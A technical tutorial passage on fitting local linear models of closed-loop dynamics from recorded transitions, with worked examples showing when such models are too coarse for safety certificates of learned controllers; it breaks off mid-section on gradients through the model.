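# Local Linear Models of Closed-Loop Dynamics Fitted from Data, and When They Are Too Coarse for Safety Certificates

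## Transitions, policies and what a safety certificate claims

A local linear model of closed-loop dynamics approximates how a controlled system moves from one moment to the next. The approximation is good near one chosen state but may be poor elsewhere. An analyst fits the model to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the controller took and the state that followed. Linear models are popular because short matrix calculations answer the standard questions about them, such as whether a disturbance dies out and how fast. Research on learned policies, such as robot controllers trained by reinforcement learning, also uses these models in safety arguments, which place much higher demands on them. A forecast can be useful if it is usually about right, but a proof that a system stays safe from every state in a region can fail because the model is badly wrong at one of them.

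### States, actions and the loop

The state, x, is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a pendulum that would be an angle and an angular velocity. The action, u, is whatever the agent applies at that moment, say a motor torque. Time advances in steps, and a transition is one recorded triple: a state, the agent's action there, and the state that followed. Behind the transitions stands a map f, the open-loop dynamics, which gives the next state x′ for any pairing of state and action:

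x′ = f(x, u)

The map f is the same whether a trained network or a person with a joystick chose the action. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, gives a more general version with a third argument for noise and outside disturbances. The noise-free version is enough to show most of the ways a safety claim can go wrong.

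A policy π is a rule that picks the action from the state, u = π(x). Once the policy is in place there is nothing left to choose, and the next state depends on the current one alone:

x′ = g(x) = f(x, π(x))

This g is the closed-loop map. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) start by treating a trained policy and its environment as one self-contained system, then study where it goes by applying g repeatedly. The state after k applications is written gᵏ(x). This assumes a deterministic policy, because a policy that samples its actions at random gives a spread of possible next states instead of a single g(x).

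### A running example

One small system is enough to carry most of the argument. Its state is a single number, which one can picture as a vehicle's deviation from the centre of its lane:

f(x, u) = 1.1x + 0.2x² + u

π(x) = −0.6x

g(x) = 0.5x + 0.2x²

The safety limit is |x| ≤ 3. With no action, a small deviation grows by about a tenth at each step. The policy subtracts 0.6 times the deviation, so a small deviation roughly halves at each step. Dropping the squared term gives x′ = 0.5x, the linearisation of the loop at zero.

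| State now | Next state, linearisation | Next state, true loop |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

At 0.1 the difference between the linear model and the true loop is negligible. At 3 the linear model predicts a return towards the centre, well within the limit, but the true loop exceeds the limit and does not come back. From 3.3 the state moves to about 3.83 and then to about 4.85.

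### Jacobians and what they leave out

The linearisation comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. For a function of one variable and a reference point a,

g(a + d) = g(a) + g′(a)·d + R(d)

The first two terms are the tangent line at a. The remainder R(d) is everything the tangent line misses. Taylor's theorem in its basic form promises only that R(d) shrinks faster than d as d goes to zero, which tells an analyst nothing about its size at any particular distance. To get a number one needs a curvature bound: a constant L such that the second derivative stays between −L and L all the way from a to a + d. Then

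|R(d)| ≤ (L/2)·d²

In the running example the second derivative is 0.4 everywhere, so L = 0.4, and at distance 3 the bound is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. This equals the gap between 1.5 and 3.3. The bound is exact here because the second derivative is constant, but it is usually larger than the actual error. Because the bound grows with the square of the distance, a region twice as wide allows four times the error at its edge.

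For vectors the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output changes with the j-th input. The open-loop dynamics have one Jacobian A with respect to the state and another, B, with respect to the action. For small changes dx and du around a reference state x̄ and action ū,

f(x̄ + dx, ū + du) = f(x̄, ū) + A·dx + B·du + remainder

and the length of the remainder is at most L/2 times the squared distance ‖dx‖² + ‖du‖², if L bounds the second derivatives in every direction. In the running example A is 1.1 and B is 1.

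A pendulum balanced upright is a slightly richer example. In convenient units, with angle θ, velocity ω and a short time step h, a simple model is θ′ = θ + hω and ω′ = ω + h·sin θ + hu. At the upright position, the rows of A are (1, h) and (h, 1), because the slope of sin θ at zero is 1. The remainder is h(sin θ − θ), with a magnitude of about 0.0002h at a tenth of a radian and 0.16h at one radian.

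An analyst who has only recorded transitions does not know A and B and has to estimate them, usually by least squares. The matrices in the fitted model Âx + B̂u + ĉ differ from the true Jacobians, and this estimation error is separate from the remainder. More data can shrink the estimation error but not the remainder, which is there because the true dynamics are nonlinear.

### Three things "safe" can mean

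People use the word "safe" for several quite different statements about g, and a linear model supports them to very different degrees.

The weakest concerns an equilibrium, a state x̄ with g(x̄) = x̄. The stability claim is that trajectories from nearby return to it:

there is an r > 0 such that, for every x with ‖x − x̄‖ < r, gᵏ(x) → x̄ as k → ∞

The full definition also rules out large excursions on the way back. Schoellig and colleagues combine both requirements in one bound on the distance to x̄, which is small when the start is close and shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The claim does not fix the size of r, which could be as small as a millimetre.

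An invariance claim names its set S in advance:

for every x in S, g(x) is in S

The condition covers a single step, but the state after that step is again in S, so the condition applies again at every later step. If S also lies inside the permitted set, the system is safe from every starting state in S. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that checking trajectories directly means reasoning about all possible futures, whereas this condition concerns one state at a time. The permitted set often cannot serve as S because, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, a system can satisfy every constraint now and already be unable to avoid breaking one later.

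The remaining kind of claim has a time limit. It takes a starting set I, an unsafe set D and a number of steps k:

for every x in I and every t from 0 to k, gᵗ(x) is not in D

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call this the avoid property and pair it with a reach property, which requires every starting state to also reach a goal set at some step.

In the running example, zero is stable, but the interval from −3 to 3 is not invariant because 3 goes to 3.3. The time-limited claim is that |x| does not exceed 3 within k steps from any start between −2.6 and 2.6. The worst start is 2.6, and its successors are roughly 2.65, 2.73, 2.86 and 3.07, so the claim holds for k = 3 and fails for k = 4. An invariant set that contains I and avoids D would prove the claim for every k, but no such set exists here. Stability at zero does not help because it applies only to starts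 near enough to zero, and 2.6 is too far away.

### How one state refutes a claim

A single exception refutes a "for every" claim, so the state 3 is enough to show that the interval from −3 to 3 is not invariant. Only states above about 2.82, which make up 3% of the interval, leave it in one step. Someone who tested twenty states at random would have a better than even chance of seeing no violation.

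The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification on this basis. Verification means trying to prove the claim for all starts, while falsification means looking for one start from which the system breaks it, which would prove the claim's negation. Falsification is easier and needs fewer assumptions about the system because the search does not have to be exhaustive. However, failing to find such a start does not prove the claim.

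The stability claim is different because it only requires that some r exists. The failure at 3 doesn't refute it, since we can choose r = 2. Refuting it would require bad states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. A linearisation is well suited to stability claims because the analyst can shrink the neighbourhood until the remainder no longer matters, but it is risky when the claim is about a named region, which the analyst can't shrink.

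A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the closed loop has a safety property for every state in a specified set. The proof often uses a Lyapunov function, which is a function v that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step, like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) uses the standard result that any set of the form v(x) ≤ c is invariant if v falls throughout it, except at the equilibrium. The same function can therefore be used to prove stability and to identify a safe region. In the running example with v(x) = x², the linear model predicts that v falls from 9 to 2.25 in one step from x = 3, but in the true loop v rises to 10.89.

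### Two ways to be too coarse

A one-step linear model can be too coarse because its linear form cannot match a true map that bends or jumps within the region. The gap of 1.8 at x = 3 is an example. A walking robot whose foot meets the floor partway across the region is a worse case, because the dynamics can change abruptly on contact, and there is no Jacobian to estimate at such a break.

The analysis can also be too coarse because it looks only one step ahead, which can lead to a wrong conclusion even if the one-step map is perfect. The state 2.6 passes a one-step check against the limit with plenty of room, but three steps after that it is over the limit. A one-step test can also reject safe loops, because some of them push a quantity up for a step or two before bringing it down, and the test may demand no increase at any step. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*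 (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair for barrier certificates, which are functions with a level that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. An ordinary barrier certificate may never rise along a trajectory, but a "k-inductive" one may rise up to k − 1 times, each time by a limited amount, provided that it has no net rise over any k consecutive steps.

The two faults need different fixes. A more flexible model does not help an analysis that stops after one step, and extending the analysis over more steps with a poor one-step model mostly repeats that model's error.

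### Why anyone wants such a model

An evaluator often can't analyse the true dynamics directly. Samari and colleagues observe that accurate models are frequently unavailable, and that the models people do have tend to be either simplified or too complicated to use. The evaluator has a log of transitions instead.

Some methods train a neural network on the log instead. The method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) first learns neural models of the closed-loop dynamics and the safety condition from samples, then trains another network to mark out a safe region and uses a verifier to check it. A neural model of the dynamics can follow curvature that a linear model misses. But a proof about the learned model is not yet a proof about the system, and Samari and colleagues describe the mismatch between model and system as difficult to quantify.

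Checking a certificate is also hard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark of this type, in which the property must hold over an entire bounded state space and the software must handle the dynamics, the policy and the certificate network together. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle in verifying control loops with neural controllers. Manganaris and colleagues note that many tools accept only fairly small feedforward networks, while the best current robot policies use transformers and diffusion models.

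There is decent evidence that a local linear model can be enough to establish stability at a point. In *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, Abuduweili and Liu (2026) used logged transitions from four simulated systems with unknown dynamics, all of which fall away from their target without active control. Their baseline was a popular kind of learned model, in which a neural encoder maps the state to a longer vector whose dynamics are approximately linear. They designed 40 controllers on such models. All 40 were stable according to the model but unstable near the target on the simulated system. In one case, the model predicted recovery from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but the simulated pole fell over. When Abuduweili and Liu instead forced the learned model to agree, near the target, with a plain linear fit to nearby transitions, all 40 of the resulting controllers stabilised the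 system. This result supports only the claim of stability within some unspecified distance r of the target. To certify an invariant region, they also had to assume explicit bounds on the curvature and the model error.

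## Fitting a linear model to transitions near a state

The linear fit used for Abduweili and Liu's 40 stable controllers is an ordinary regression on transitions from near the target. The regression takes a few lines of code, but choosing the transitions is hard, because the same formula gives a good Jacobian with one batch and a badly wrong one with another, and the fit can look equally good both times.

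### The regression step by step

The analyst picks a reference state x̄ and a reference action ū, usually an equilibrium and the action that holds the system there. The analyst then writes states and actions as deviations from these references, dx = x − x̄ and du = u − ū.

The deviations need comparable units before anyone can say which transitions are nearby. A pendulum's angle might be in radians and its velocity in radians per second, and a distance has to add the two somehow. Switching the angle to degrees makes it count 57 times as much, so a different set of transitions becomes "near" although the pendulum is the same. The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by its typical range. If the diagonal matrices Sₓ and Sᵤ hold those ranges, a fit Âₛ, B̂ₛ in scaled coordinates converts back through

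Â = Sₓ Âₛ Sₓ⁻¹ and B̂ = Sₓ B̂ₛ Sᵤ⁻¹

Any curvature bound has to use the same scaled units as the distance.

The next step is to choose a neighbourhood of the reference state and action. A hard cutoff keeps only transitions within a radius q of this pair. A softer rule gives transition i a weight wᵢ that falls with its distance dᵢ from the pair, for instance exp(−dᵢ²/2h²) for some width h. Abuduweili and Liu use decreasing weights. Either rule should depend only on the state and action, not on the next state. Discarding transitions that ended far away removes the cases in which a deviation grew, so the fitted system appears more stable than the real one.

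The fit chooses Â, B̂ and ĉ to minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ‖xᵢ′ − Â·dxᵢ − B̂·duᵢ − ĉ‖² + λ(‖Â‖² + ‖B̂‖² + ‖ĉ‖²)

The sum is the weighted squared prediction error. The other term, ridge regularisation, penalises large coefficients. The analyst sets the strength of this penalty with λ, which may be zero. In these coordinates, ĉ estimates f(x̄, ū), the state that follows the reference pair.

No search is necessary, because the objective is quadratic in the unknowns. Put each transition's inputs into one vector, zᵢ = (dxᵢ, duᵢ, 1), and the unknowns into one matrix, Θ̂ = [Â B̂ ĉ]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

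Θ̂ = (Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ′zᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

*Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems with Finite Data* (Xin, Chiu and Sundaram, 2023) analyses the equal-weight version of this estimator. For a single state variable with an offset and no penalty, the estimated slope is a covariance divided by a variance.

### The offset, and data from one side

Take the running example, f(x, u) = 1.1x + 0.2x² + u, with no noise, unlimited data, and actions that vary around zero independently of the state. If the states spread uniformly over [−1, 1], the regression recovers the true Jacobians at zero, Â = 1.1 and B̂ = 1, with an offset of ĉ = 0.067. The squared term is symmetric about zero, so it leaves the slope unchanged and adds its average value, 0.2 × 1/3, to the offset.

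If the states are spread over [0, 2] instead, B̂ is still 1, but Â = 1.5 and ĉ = −0.133. The value 1.5 is the true slope at x = 1, the middle of the data, so using it as the slope at zero gives an error of 0.4. More data from [0, 2] will not remove this error.

The residuals do not reveal the problem. They range from −0.067 to 0.133 with the same distribution in both cases, so every measure of fit based on them is identical. Shrinking the interval helps, since one-sided data on [0, r] give a slope of 1.1 + 0.2r, which is 1.14 when r = 0.2.

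Whether to fit an offset depends on what the analyst knows about the system's equilibrium. In the 2023 analysis, Xin and colleagues include an offset because the equilibrium may be unknown. Leaving it out forces the line through zero at the reference pair. In the running example that constraint is true, and it improves the one-sided slope from 1.5 to 1.4. If the real system also drifted by 0.1 per step, the slope of the forced line would absorb the drift, which would add an error of 0.075. Abuduweili and Liu fit an offset and then centre their learned model so that the target stays at zero, which makes sense when the target is a known equilibrium.

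### The rank condition and the price of ridge

With λ = 0, the formula works only if the matrix Σwᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ has an inverse. For n state variables and m action variables, this requires the vectors zᵢ to span all n + m + 1 dimensions. The fit therefore needs at least n + m + 1 transitions, which is four for a pendulum with one motor. Even a thousand transitions are not enough if the velocity is always proportional to the angle, because the vectors then don't span every dimension.

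De Persis and Tesi (2020), in *Low-complexity Learning of Linear Quadratic Regulators from Noisy Data*, state the corresponding condition for an exactly linear system with no offset: the recorded actions and states, stacked into one matrix, must have rank n + m. They also quote a classical result that guarantees this rank if the system is controllable, meaning that suitable actions can steer it to any state, and the action sequence is "persistently exciting" of order n + 1. A sequence is persistently exciting of this order if the matrix whose columns are all its runs of n + 1 consecutive actions has full row rank. A constant push never meets this condition, however long it lasts. Full row rank requires at least nm + n + m actions, or five for the pendulum.

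Real data often barely satisfy the condition. The matrix is then invertible, but its smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, so the fit amplifies noise along the corresponding eigenvector. Ridge regularisation fixes this numerically by adding λI, with λ > 0, which makes the matrix invertible for any data but also pulls the coefficients towards zero.

Shrinking the fitted slope toward zero is dangerous for a stability claim because it can make an unstable system look stable. In the running example, the squared states of thirty transitions from [−1, 1] sum to about 10, so setting λ = 10 halves the fitted slope from 1.1 to 0.55. The true system without a controller amplifies every small deviation, but under the regularised fit, deviations nearly halve at each step.

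Regularisation can shrink the fitted coefficients almost to zero. In *Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data*, Xin, She and colleagues (2025) simulated a pendulum with heavy noise, ran 500 one-step experiments at each of three radii, and found that a positive λ reduced the error in the estimated matrices. They also chose λ by tenfold cross-validation, which fits the model on nine tenths of the data, measures the prediction error on the rest, repeats this for each tenth, and keeps the λ with the lowest error. The chosen values averaged 15.8, 14.5 and 18.5 for radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. According to the closed-form solution, these values shrink each coefficient to roughly 3%, 10% and 17% of its unregularised value. At the smallest radius, the selected model comes close to predicting that the next state is zero, whatever happens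 now. That may well be the best available prediction when the noise is 40 times the radius, but it is not evidence that the system is stable.

Penalising distance from a plausible model is safer than penalising distance from zero. For a short time step, a natural model is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged.

### How wide a neighbourhood

To see where the errors come from, write each recorded next state as the true linear part plus a noise term and a remainder. Substituting this into the closed form with λ = 0 and equal weights leaves

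Θ̂ − Θ = (Σ noiseᵢ·zᵢᵀ)(Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹ + (Σ remainderᵢ·zᵢᵀ)(Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹

So curvature also causes error in the estimated matrices, through the remainders at the sampled points. More data at the same radius averages out the noise but may not reduce this error.

The case of one state variable shows how each part depends on the radius. Suppose half of N experiments start at +q and half at −q, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The slope estimate is the difference between the two average outcomes, divided by 2q. The noise in that difference has standard deviation 2σ/√N, so the noise in the slope has standard deviation σ/(q√N). A remainder of up to βq² at each point can shift the slope by up to βq. A larger radius therefore reduces the error from noise but increases the possible error from curvature.

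Xin and colleagues proved in 2023 that the same two terms govern the general case. In their design every experiment lasts a single step. It starts at the reference pair with one coordinate of the state or action moved by q, the next experiment moves the next coordinate, and the sign flips after each full round. They assume independent noise with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and a constant β such that no component of the remainder exceeds β times the squared distance, which makes β the counterpart of L/2. For N of at least 4(n + m) and a small enough q, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ

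‖Θ̂ − Θ‖ ≤ C₁·σ/(q√N) + C₂·βq

where

C₁ = 5√(n + m)·√(log(9ⁿ/δ) + (n + m + 1)·log(1 + 4(n + m)/q²))

C₂ = √(2n(n + m))

The bound holds whether or not the system is stable, because each experiment ends before an instability has time to grow.

The best radius follows from a line of calculus. Treat C₁ and C₂ as constants and set the derivative with respect to q to zero:

q* = √(C₁σ / (C₂β)) · N^(−1/4)

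At this radius the two terms are equal, and the bound becomes 2√(C₁C₂σβ)·N^(−1/4). The 2023 paper showed that the error can be made arbitrarily small. In 2025, Xin and colleagues added this explicit rate, with a radius proportional to N^(−1/4).

With curvature, halving the error bound takes sixteen times as much data. It would take only four times as much if the system were truly linear, because the error would then fall as N^(−1/2). For C₁ = C₂ = 1, σ = 0.01 and the running example's β = 0.2, the best radius with 100 experiments is 0.071, which gives an error bound of about 0.028. With 10,000 experiments, the best radius is 0.022 and the bound is about 0.009.

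In practice an analyst rarely knows σ and β, so the formula is more useful as a rough guide than for calculating an exact neighbourhood size. A smaller neighbourhood is better when data are plentiful, and a wider one is better when they are scarce or noisy, despite the added bias. In a truly linear system, by contrast, a larger perturbation always gives a better estimate.

Most logs do not come from such a design. For arbitrary transitions, Abuduweili and Liu bound the error of each one separately. If the recorded states and actions are exact and the recorded next state is off by at most ε, the combined error of transition i is at most (L/2)dᵢ² + ε. The error in the fitted matrices is then at most a weighted sum of these bounds, with weights that depend only on where the transitions lie. The result involves no probabilities, but it needs a valid L. It also adds the noise terms as though they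 all shifted the fit in the same direction, so it does not account for noise averaging out across transitions.

### The pendulum experiments

Xin and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg, a length of 1 m and a time step of 0.05 seconds. Its angle and velocity follow

θ′ = θ + 0.05ω and ω′ = −0.49·sin θ + ω + 0.05u

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each variable. This pendulum hangs down, hence the minus sign. They used radii of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 without regularisation and averaged over ten runs. With few experiments the smaller radii could give larger errors, and with many the order reversed, as the bound suggests.

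Even with unlimited data, the regression at radius q would estimate the coefficient on the angle as −0.49·sin(q)/q, when the true value is −0.49. The error is about 0.11 at radius 1.2, 0.06 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.6.

They also tried one long run with random torques and a regression on all of the data, which is probably what a practitioner would try first. The error levelled off near 0.6, which is larger than the gravity coefficient, even when the torques were small. Small torques do not keep the pendulum near the reference point, because the noise still carries it away. Plausibly, the pendulum swung so widely that the pull of gravity averaged out and the regression missed most of it.

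On a second system, with cubic and fifth-power terms, the single-run method's computation failed because the noise and a constant drift pushed the state into a region where those terms dominated. The one-step design still worked on this system.

This is a reason for caution when fitting a model to a log of ordinary operation, but perhaps a weaker one than it looks, because the single-run fits used every sample, however distant. An analyst with the same log can keep only the transitions that start near the reference pair, which limits the curvature but discards most of the data. The one-step design requires placing the system in a chosen state thousands of times, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical on hardware. The placement need not be exact, since random errors in the starting points with a standard deviation of 0.1 had a negligible effect in the 2025 paper.

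The 2025 paper also allows a check on how tight the bound is. It repeats the pendulum test with β = 1 and a time step of 0.1 seconds, where the single-run error levels off near 1. At radius 1.2, the curvature term of the bound is about 4.2, while the true slope error with unlimited data would be about 0.22. The bound correctly describes how the error scales, but here it overstates the curvature error by a factor of nearly twenty, so a certificate that relied on it would reject almost everything.

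### Plus-and-minus pairs

Part of the slack comes from the sign flips. A quadratic remainder has the same value at +q and at −q, so it cancels when the regression takes the difference. In the running example with no action, f(1) = 1.3 and f(−1) = −0.9. The slope between those points is 2.2/2 = 1.1, which is exactly right, while the slope from 0 to 1 is 1.3. The squared term moves into the offset, which is the average of 1.3 and −0.9, or 0.2.

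Likewise for vectors, if every deviation z has a partner −z with equal weight, all the quadratic terms cancel from Â and B̂, including products of a state and an action. Only cubic and higher odd terms then shift the slope, by an amount proportional to q² instead of q. If the third derivatives are bounded, balancing this shift against the noise gives a radius proportional to N^(−1/6) and an error that falls as N^(−1/3), which is faster than N^(−1/4). The bound of Xin and colleagues does not reflect this cancellation because it depends on the largest possible size of the remainders and not on their signs.

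The cancellation depends on pairs that straddle the reference point. The 2025 paper covers the case where they can't, because physical limits confine the experiments to an allowed region. The pairs then straddle another point, and the regression estimates the slope there, as it did for states on [0, 2]. In simulations with 10,000 experiments each, which left hardly any noise error, the error grew as the centre of the pairs moved away from the reference point. If the allowed region excludes the reference point, some of this error can remain even with unlimited data.

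### Why one policy's data cannot separate A from B

So far the actions have varied independently of the states. In a log from a deployed agent they usually don't, because the policy computes each action from the state.

Suppose every transition in the running example comes from the policy u = −0.6x, near enough to zero that the squared term is negligible. A linear model with coefficients a and b predicts

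x′ = ax + bu = (a − 0.6b)x

The data determine only a − 0.6b, which is 0.5. The true pair (a, b) = (1.1, 1) fits, and so do (0.5, 0) and (1.7, 2). All three make the same prediction for every transition in the log, but their predictions differ once the policy changes.

| Fitted pair (a, b) | Slope under u = −0.6x | Slope under u = −x | Slope with no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
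| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.7, 2) | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.7 |

If the pair (0.5, 0) is correct, the controller has no effect, and the vehicle would return to its lane with the controller switched off. If (1.7, 2) is correct, switching the controller off would make a deviation grow by 70% at each step. The difference doesn't matter to an analyst who only wants to study the loop under the logged policy, since that loop depends only on a − 0.6b. Analyzing a retrained or adjusted policy requires knowing a and b separately.

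A deterministic linear policy makes du a fixed matrix times dx. The vectors zᵢ then span at most n + 1 dimensions instead of n + m + 1, so the rank condition fails regardless of the number of transitions. A smooth nonlinear policy is almost linear near the reference state, so the regression matrix is almost singular. The little independent variation in the actions comes from the policy's curvature, and its effect on the fit can be hard to separate from that of curvature in the dynamics.

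Without regularisation, the software may report a singular matrix. With a small ridge penalty, it instead returns approximately the pair closest to zero that satisfies a − 0.6b = 0.5, which is about (0.37, −0.22). The sign of b is wrong, so the model predicts that a push to the right moves the vehicle left. This is worse than an error message because the model predicts the logged transitions as well as the true coefficients do, and cross-validation on the same log would not reveal the mistake.

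Adding a random term e to the input solves this problem. The input becomes u = −0.6x + e, where e averages zero and is independent of the state. Then x′ = (a − 0.6b)x + be, so b can be estimated from how x′ responds to e. If e has standard deviation s, the standard error of b is about σ/(s√N), the same formula as before with s in place of the radius. With noise of σ = 0.1, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 16 transitions if s = 0.5 and about 400 if s = 0.1.

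Larger variation therefore reduces the amount of data needed, but it makes the agent perform worse than it could. It also spreads the states out. Near zero in the running example, action noise of size s alone produces a state spread of about 1.15s, so the model is fitted over a wider neighbourhood, where curvature has more effect. Larger variation can also be unsafe. From x = 2.4, the unperturbed loop moves to 2.35 and eventually returns to the centre. Adding 0.2 to a single action makes the next state 2.55, which is beyond the point at 2.5 where the loop starts to run away, and the vehicle then exceeds the limit of 3. Nobody may want to experiment in the states where accurate matrices matter most for a certificate.

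Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Learned Locally Linear Models for Nonlinear Policy Optimization*, analysed a version that leaves the feedback running and never resets the system to a chosen intermediate state. They repeat a trajectory many times from the same start, adding a perturbation of fixed size and random sign to each component of every action. Correlating each perturbation with the later states gives the effect of an action at one step on the state at a later step. The effect on the next state gives B. The way effects carry over from one step to the next gives the closed-loop matrix, and subtracting the known contribution of the feedback leaves A. Because only the actions vary, the method needs a controllable system, and it cannot recover the matrices for the first few steps, before the perturbations have reached every state variable. Both the perturbation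 size and the error shrink as N^(−1/4), the same rate as for the one-step design.

### From robot arms in 2015 to current practice

Local linear fits became prominent in robot learning through guided policy search, a method that trains simple controllers for particular trajectories and then trains a neural network to imitate them. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, used it to teach a PR2 robot tasks such as assembling a toy aeroplane and screwing caps onto bottles. They fitted a separate linear model for each time step of a movement, using samples from the latest controller. They then used those models to compute a better controller, limiting how far its trajectories could depart from the previous ones so that the models stayed mostly valid. After each update they collected new samples and fitted the models again.

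Their controllers were random by design, so the actions varied as the regression requires. The cost function determined how much they varied, with less variation in directions where deviations would raise the cost more. This sensibly limits how much exploration raises the cost, but it also means that the data vary least in the directions where mistakes matter most.

A robot arm has many state variables, so fitting a separate regression at every time step would have required too many trials, and real trials are slow. Levine and colleagues therefore used a prior, a starting estimate that the samples then adjust. They pooled transitions from all time steps and several earlier rounds and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the pool as overlapping clusters. Within each cluster, the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise. For each time step, they found which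 clusters its samples belonged to, averaged those clusters into a prior mean and covariance, and combined these with the samples. The approach works with many fewer samples than there are state variables, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution. The clusters also suit robots that touch objects, because their dynamics are roughly piecewise linear.

When the samples at a time step do not cover some direction, the fitted matrices rely on data from other times and other controllers in that direction. This works very well for learning, because a bad model causes one poor trial and the next round corrects it. It is more doubtful for a certificate, because the result looks no different from a direct measurement.

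Levine and colleagues used a rough check on whether they had enough data. They compared the cost predicted by the fitted models with the average cost of the actual trials. If the two differed by more than one standard deviation, they added a sample to the next round, and if the two agreed to within half a standard deviation, they removed one. The check measures average performance over a whole movement, so it can pass while individual coefficients are wrong.

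The 2023 analysis by Pfrommer and colleagues gave the first rigorous guarantees for this alternation between fitting and improving, in a simplified form, on general nonlinear systems. It also compared local fits, computed by regularised least squares, with the more common approach of training a neural network on the dynamics and differentiating it. The networks had very low prediction errors on training and test data, yet the controllers built on them hardly improved with more data. On a pendulum, the local fits beat every network except an idealised one that also received the true Jacobians during training on near-optimal trajectories. On a quadrotor the networks did better, and the suspected reason is that the local method starts from scratch each round instead of reusing old data. The pendulum result illustrates that a model can make accurate predictions without having accurate derivatives,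 which a stability analysis depends on.

Gupta and Moore (2026) use the same regression in *Stochastic Multiple Shooting Trajectory Optimization via Sequential Local Policy Evaluation*. They plan a robot's movement in segments and need Jacobians along the way to build feedback controllers. In one test, the dynamics were a neural network with added noise. Finite differences, which estimate a slope from evaluations a tiny distance apart, gave badly conditioned Jacobians, probably because the noise term σ/(q√N) is large when q is minute and N is about two. Gupta and Moore instead drew many random states and actions around each point of the planned trajectory and ran least squares. Because they drew the actions independently of the states, A and B were separable from the start. They can also constrain known zeros in the Jacobians, which leaves fewer coefficients to estimate.

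In Abuduweili and Liu's 2026 experiments on a cart balancing two linked poles, controllers designed directly from the local fit succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 83% for the learned model that incorporates the same kind of fit. Most of those trials started close enough to upright for a local controller to recover. When the task was to swing a single pole up from large angles, with two milliseconds to plan each action, the local fit succeeded in 50% of trials and the learned model in all of them.

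## Joining the fitted model to a policy

The fitted model predicts the next state from a state and an action. In a closed loop the policy supplies the action, so substituting π(x) leaves a prediction that depends on the state alone:

ĝ(x) = Âx + B̂π(x) + ĉ

Here x and π(x) stand for deviations from the reference state and action, as they did in the fit. The map ĝ approximates the closed-loop map g, and by the chain rule its Jacobian is

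Dĝ(x) = Â + B̂Dπ(x)

where Dπ(x) is the Jacobian of the policy, with a row for each action variable and a column for each state variable. The matrix Â carries a deviation forward directly, and B̂Dπ(x) adds the effect of the policy's reaction to it.

For the upright pendulum with time step h = 0.1, the rows of A are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), and B is the column (0, 0.1). The policy u = −3θ − 2ω has Jacobian (−3, −2), so the closed-loop Jacobian has rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.8). Its spectral radius is about 0.91, compared with 1.1 for A alone.

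The policy term also separates feedback from replay. In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) contrast the two Jacobians, noting that only A governs how a disturbance evolves if the actions do not respond to the state. Replaying the recorded actions of the running example's policy from the same start reproduces the trajectory, but a small disturbance now grows by a tenth at each step instead of halving, as it would under the live policy. Replaying logged actions is therefore a poor test of a policy's stability.

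### Keeping the policy or linearising it too

The analyst usually has the policy π as a formula or a network, so ĝ can use it without approximation. Alternatively, the analyst can replace π with its tangent at the reference state, π(0) + Kx with K = Dπ(0), which makes the composed map linear with matrix Â + B̂K. At an equilibrium, both versions have the same Jacobian and lead to the same conclusion about stability, but they can differ a lot farther away.

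Suppose the steering in the running example has a maximum magnitude of 0.6. The policy is then −0.6x for |x| ≤ 1, and its magnitude stays at 0.6 for larger |x|.

| State now | Linear model, linearised policy | Linear model, full policy | True loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The model predicts recovery from any positive deviation with the linearised policy, but only from deviations below 6, where 1.1x − 0.6 = x, with the full policy. The limit in the true loop is 1.5. Using the full policy removes the error from linearising the policy, but not the error from linearising the dynamics.

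Keeping the policy also makes the analysis harder, because the eigenvalues of one matrix no longer describe the whole map. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) connect a linear model to the unaltered neural policy and add a block of bounded size that represents all of the linear model's error.

### Gradients through the model

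For a neural policy, Dπ(x) comes from automatic differentiation, the technique that deep-learning libraries use for training. It breaks the program into elementary operations and multiplies their derivatives together by the chain rule. The same procedure gives derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters φ. For one step of the composed map,

∂ĝ/∂φ = B̂ · ∂π(x)/∂φ

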